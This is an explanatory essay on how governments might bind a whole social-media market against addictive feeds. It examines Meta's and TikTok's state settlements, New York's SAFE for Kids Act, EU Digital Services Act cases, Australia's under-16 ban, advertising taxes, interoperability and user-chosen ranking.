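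South Korea's limit on late-night gaming covered only part of the market. From 2011, it barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., but it left out most mobile games. The government announced in 2021 that it would abolish the rule, partly because young people had moved to their phones. Many of them would have moved anyway as phones improved, so the shift can't all be attributed to the rule.

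### Paying states to regulate rivals

In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, the lawyer Daphne Keller (2026) objects to the conditional payment that the settlement uses to try to bring the rivals in. She calls it a "bounty" that a corporation pays to state officials for imposing particular rules on its competitors, and she has found no precedent for it. She calculates that the 51 attorneys general will get an average of about $235 million each, or $333 million if the rivals join.

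The extra $98 million could distort a state's judgement. An attorney general with a doubtful case against YouTube now has a reason to pursue it, and to insist on Meta's terms in any settlement even if different terms would suit YouTube better. Teenagers watch YouTube for homework and music as well as for Shorts, so a one-hour limit on the whole service might be a clumsy remedy. Meta helped write that remedy for its competitors, who had no part in the negotiations.

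The states can reply that they were investigating or suing these companies anyway, and that YouTube and TikTok remain free to refuse and defend themselves in court. Anyone who thinks that competition causes the harm should also want the states to pursue every large platform. But the states could have done that without making part of Meta's payment conditional. They could, for example, have taken the whole $17 billion unconditionally, or made only Meta's stricter duties depend on its rivals, which would have kept the conditional promise without paying the states to pursue those rivals.

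Keller's constitutional objection applies to the unconditional terms too. The First Amendment bars many of the child-safety laws that states have proposed, and she argues that settlements let governments get the same results by private agreement. In September 2025, for example, a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't require platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, although it let most of the same law stand. A year later, California got Meta to agree to the same change.

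A company can give up its own right to object, and parties to lawsuits often agree to more than a court could have ordered, but teenagers, who have a right to receive information, weren't parties. Keller points out that such deals give affected users, including children, no meaningful chance to challenge them. Here the court entered the judgment on the day it received the motion. She thinks the commitments may or may not make children safer, and that they do major harm to free expression, privacy and competition.

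The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy, because Meta has to estimate adults' ages as well in order to limit teenagers' use. Meta wants app stores to do part of this work, and says it will keep campaigning for laws that require them to verify ages and get a parent's approval for downloads. Such a law would apply equally to Meta's rivals, but it would mostly burden Apple and Google, and it wouldn't limit how any feed holds attention. Meta's support for it is therefore poor evidence that the company wants a common rule on design.

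Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, suggest that the settlement could benefit Meta by bringing its rivals under the same rules while leaving its core recommendation business largely intact. If all four companies accept these terms, they will still use the same kind of feed to compete for fewer hours of teenagers' time.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

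TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. According to Keller, it agreed to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Some of the settlement's wording is identical to Meta's, but she considers the product changes weak by comparison.

Alabama signed agreements with both Meta and TikTok, and they give it conflicting incentives. Meta pays states more if they get other companies to accept its terms, while TikTok pays Alabama more if other states accept TikTok's terms. Alabama gets more from TikTok if weak terms spread quickly, but it gets more from Meta only if TikTok accepts terms that match Meta's.

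If TikTok signs similar deals with most other states, somebody will have to decide whether its duties are "substantively equivalent" to Meta's. A generous reading would start Phase II while TikTok kept looser limits, which is the disadvantage Meta says it wants to avoid. A strict reading could keep Phase II from ever starting, because states that had already settled with TikTok would have lost much of their leverage over TikTok.

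YouTube and Snap have settled with individual teenagers since August. But Meta's settlement didn't cover them or TikTok when Spangler reported on the research letter on 25 November, and the companies didn't immediately comment. Three months is a short time to negotiate with dozens of states, so their absence doesn't yet show that the conditional promise has failed, though it does mean that the stricter half of the settlement currently protects nobody.

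Another weakness of listing rivals by name is that teenagers could move to an unlisted app, and the market would still count as covered under Phase II. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Newsday in August that only Congress can make the protections permanent and apply them to every platform.

### Which rule suits which cause

Governments have several ways to bind a whole market, and each works on a different cause of harmful feeds.

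| Tool | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common design rules | Competition between platforms | Use can move to apps outside the rule |
| Minimum ages | Children's self-control and pressure from friends | Children evade the checks, and adults' feeds stay the same |
| Taxes or limits on advertising | Selling attention | A low tax may leave the most profitable design unchanged |
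| Interoperability | Users who can't leave without losing their friends | New rivals may run equally engaging feeds |
| User-chosen ranking | Feeds that follow clicks instead of wishes | Few people change their settings |

### Common design rules

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in June 2024, restricts ranking more than the settlement does. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not give anyone under 18 a feed that selects posts using data about them or their device. It may still show them posts from accounts they follow and results they searched for. Platforms also need a parent's consent to notify minors about personalized feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Attorney General Letitia James proposed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she finalizes them. The proposed rules would apply the law to services whose users spend at least a fifth of their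 time on such feeds.

New York also signed Meta's settlement, which requires teenagers to ask for an unpersonalised feed. The state's own law would make that feed the default for them on every large platform at once. Meta, TikTok and YouTube would all lose some engagement, but they would lose much less of it to one another. Teenagers might not see better posts, since the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment showed people a larger share of untrustworthy content.

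The European Union has challenged the features that the American settlement did not address. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok would have to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

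The Commission has already got TikTok to withdraw one feature. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and made a binding commitment that August never to bring them back in the EU. But the rewards were new and easy to remove, while infinite scroll is much more central to the product.

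Regulators can still enforce a general law against one company at a time. The Commission began its case on addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and a similar one against Meta in May. If TikTok has to add breaks a year before Instagram does, it risks losing users to Instagram, which a common rule was supposed to prevent. The Commission could reduce this risk by setting the same deadline for every company with the same feature.

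Rules can help incumbents or challengers, depending on where the threshold falls. The 45-million-user threshold spares newcomers the cost of risk assessments, but it also lets a fast-growing app use methods its larger rivals have given up. A rule without a threshold prevents this, but Meta can afford age checks and annual audits far more easily than a company with thirty staff. A sensible compromise would apply cheap duties, such as silencing notifications at night, to all platforms and expensive ones only to large platforms.

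### Minimum ages

Australia has gone furthest with age limits. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government at first planned to exempt YouTube, but dropped the exemption in July 2025 after YouTube's competitors objected and the online safety regulator advised against it. Rivals can help expose gaps in a rule, because each has a reason to look for those that favour the others.

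In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a rule with large fines can make every major platform give up young users within weeks, which none had done voluntarily. But a child can have several accounts, open a new one with a false age, or watch YouTube without logging in. Downloads of smaller apps such as Lemon8 and Yope also rose as the ban approached, and the regulator asked both to check whether the law applied to them.

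An age limit can help with pressure from friends, because it removes many of a child's friends from an app at once. This comes closer to the outcome that Bursztyn and colleagues' students preferred on average, in which TikTok disappeared for everybody. But an age limit of 16 doesn't change the feed people get once they turn 16. It could even weaken the case for safer designs if companies can say that only adults use their apps.

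A rule that binds every company on paper still has to be enforced, and it won't necessarily change what children do. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of video games on ordinary days and banned them from playing at night, across the whole industry. David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play for a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so the total could hide a fall among children.

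### Taxes and limits on advertising

If the business model causes the harm, binding rivals to the same rules isn't enough. A tax on advertising revenue, which seems to address the cause directly, may change very little. In the example of two platforms, an engaging feed brings a company 3 extra hours of attention, but lost trust and legal risk offset the equivalent of 1.5 hours. A 10% tax reduces the gain to the equivalent of 2.7 hours, which still exceeds 1.5, so the company keeps the engaging feed. The tax would have to exceed 50% to make restraint more profitable. Without the lost trust and legal risk, no tax below 100% would be enough.

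Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022, at up to 10% of revenue from advertisements shown in the state. The legislature passed the tax to fund schools, so it is a poor test of whether taxation can change feeds, and its rate is far below what the example requires.

A tax on long use would be better targeted. A government could leave the first hour of each user's day untaxed and tax every later hour at more than its advertising is worth. Companies would then have no reason to extend a session, whether or not they had rivals. They would have to report each person's time to the tax authority, or at least prove their totals. The tax would also treat a heavy user enjoying a long film the same as one who couldn't stop scrolling.

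The EU's Digital Services Act instead restricts a source of revenue. It bans platforms from using profiles of minors to target advertisements at them, which makes a teenager's attention less valuable. Teenagers are still valuable to a platform, because a person who forms the habit of using it at 14 may see advertisements there for decades. Meta's internal estimate that losing teenage users would cost it $12 billion suggests that companies consider this long-term value.

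### Interoperability and a choice of ranking

Interoperability lets people on different services reach one another, as they can with email. It addresses one form of lock-in, where users dislike an app but stay because their friends are there. A Utah law passed in 2025 requires social media companies to let users move their data and to share content with other services through open protocols. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services that request it, but has no equivalent requirement for social feeds.

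This remedy would have done more in 2012 than it can now, because people now spend little of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. A new app that could show those posts would still have to compete with recommended video, and might start recommending video too. In Banchio and colleagues' model, making it easier to switch doesn't help when few users notice the harm, which is another reason for caution.

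Of the tools in the table, though, interoperability is the least likely to protect the largest companies, because it takes away an advantage they have over newcomers. Its main danger is to privacy. The personal data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from an outside app that Facebook had allowed to collect information about users' friends. An incumbent can also use that danger as an excuse to make connecting to its platform slow or awkward, so the law has to specify who judges whether a security objection is genuine.

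It is simpler to require platforms to offer a choice of ranking. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The order helps users who choose a different feed, but few people use such controls. A rule about the default feed would reach the rest. Because it would apply to every platform, no company could gain users by making the non-profiled feed harder to find than its rivals do.
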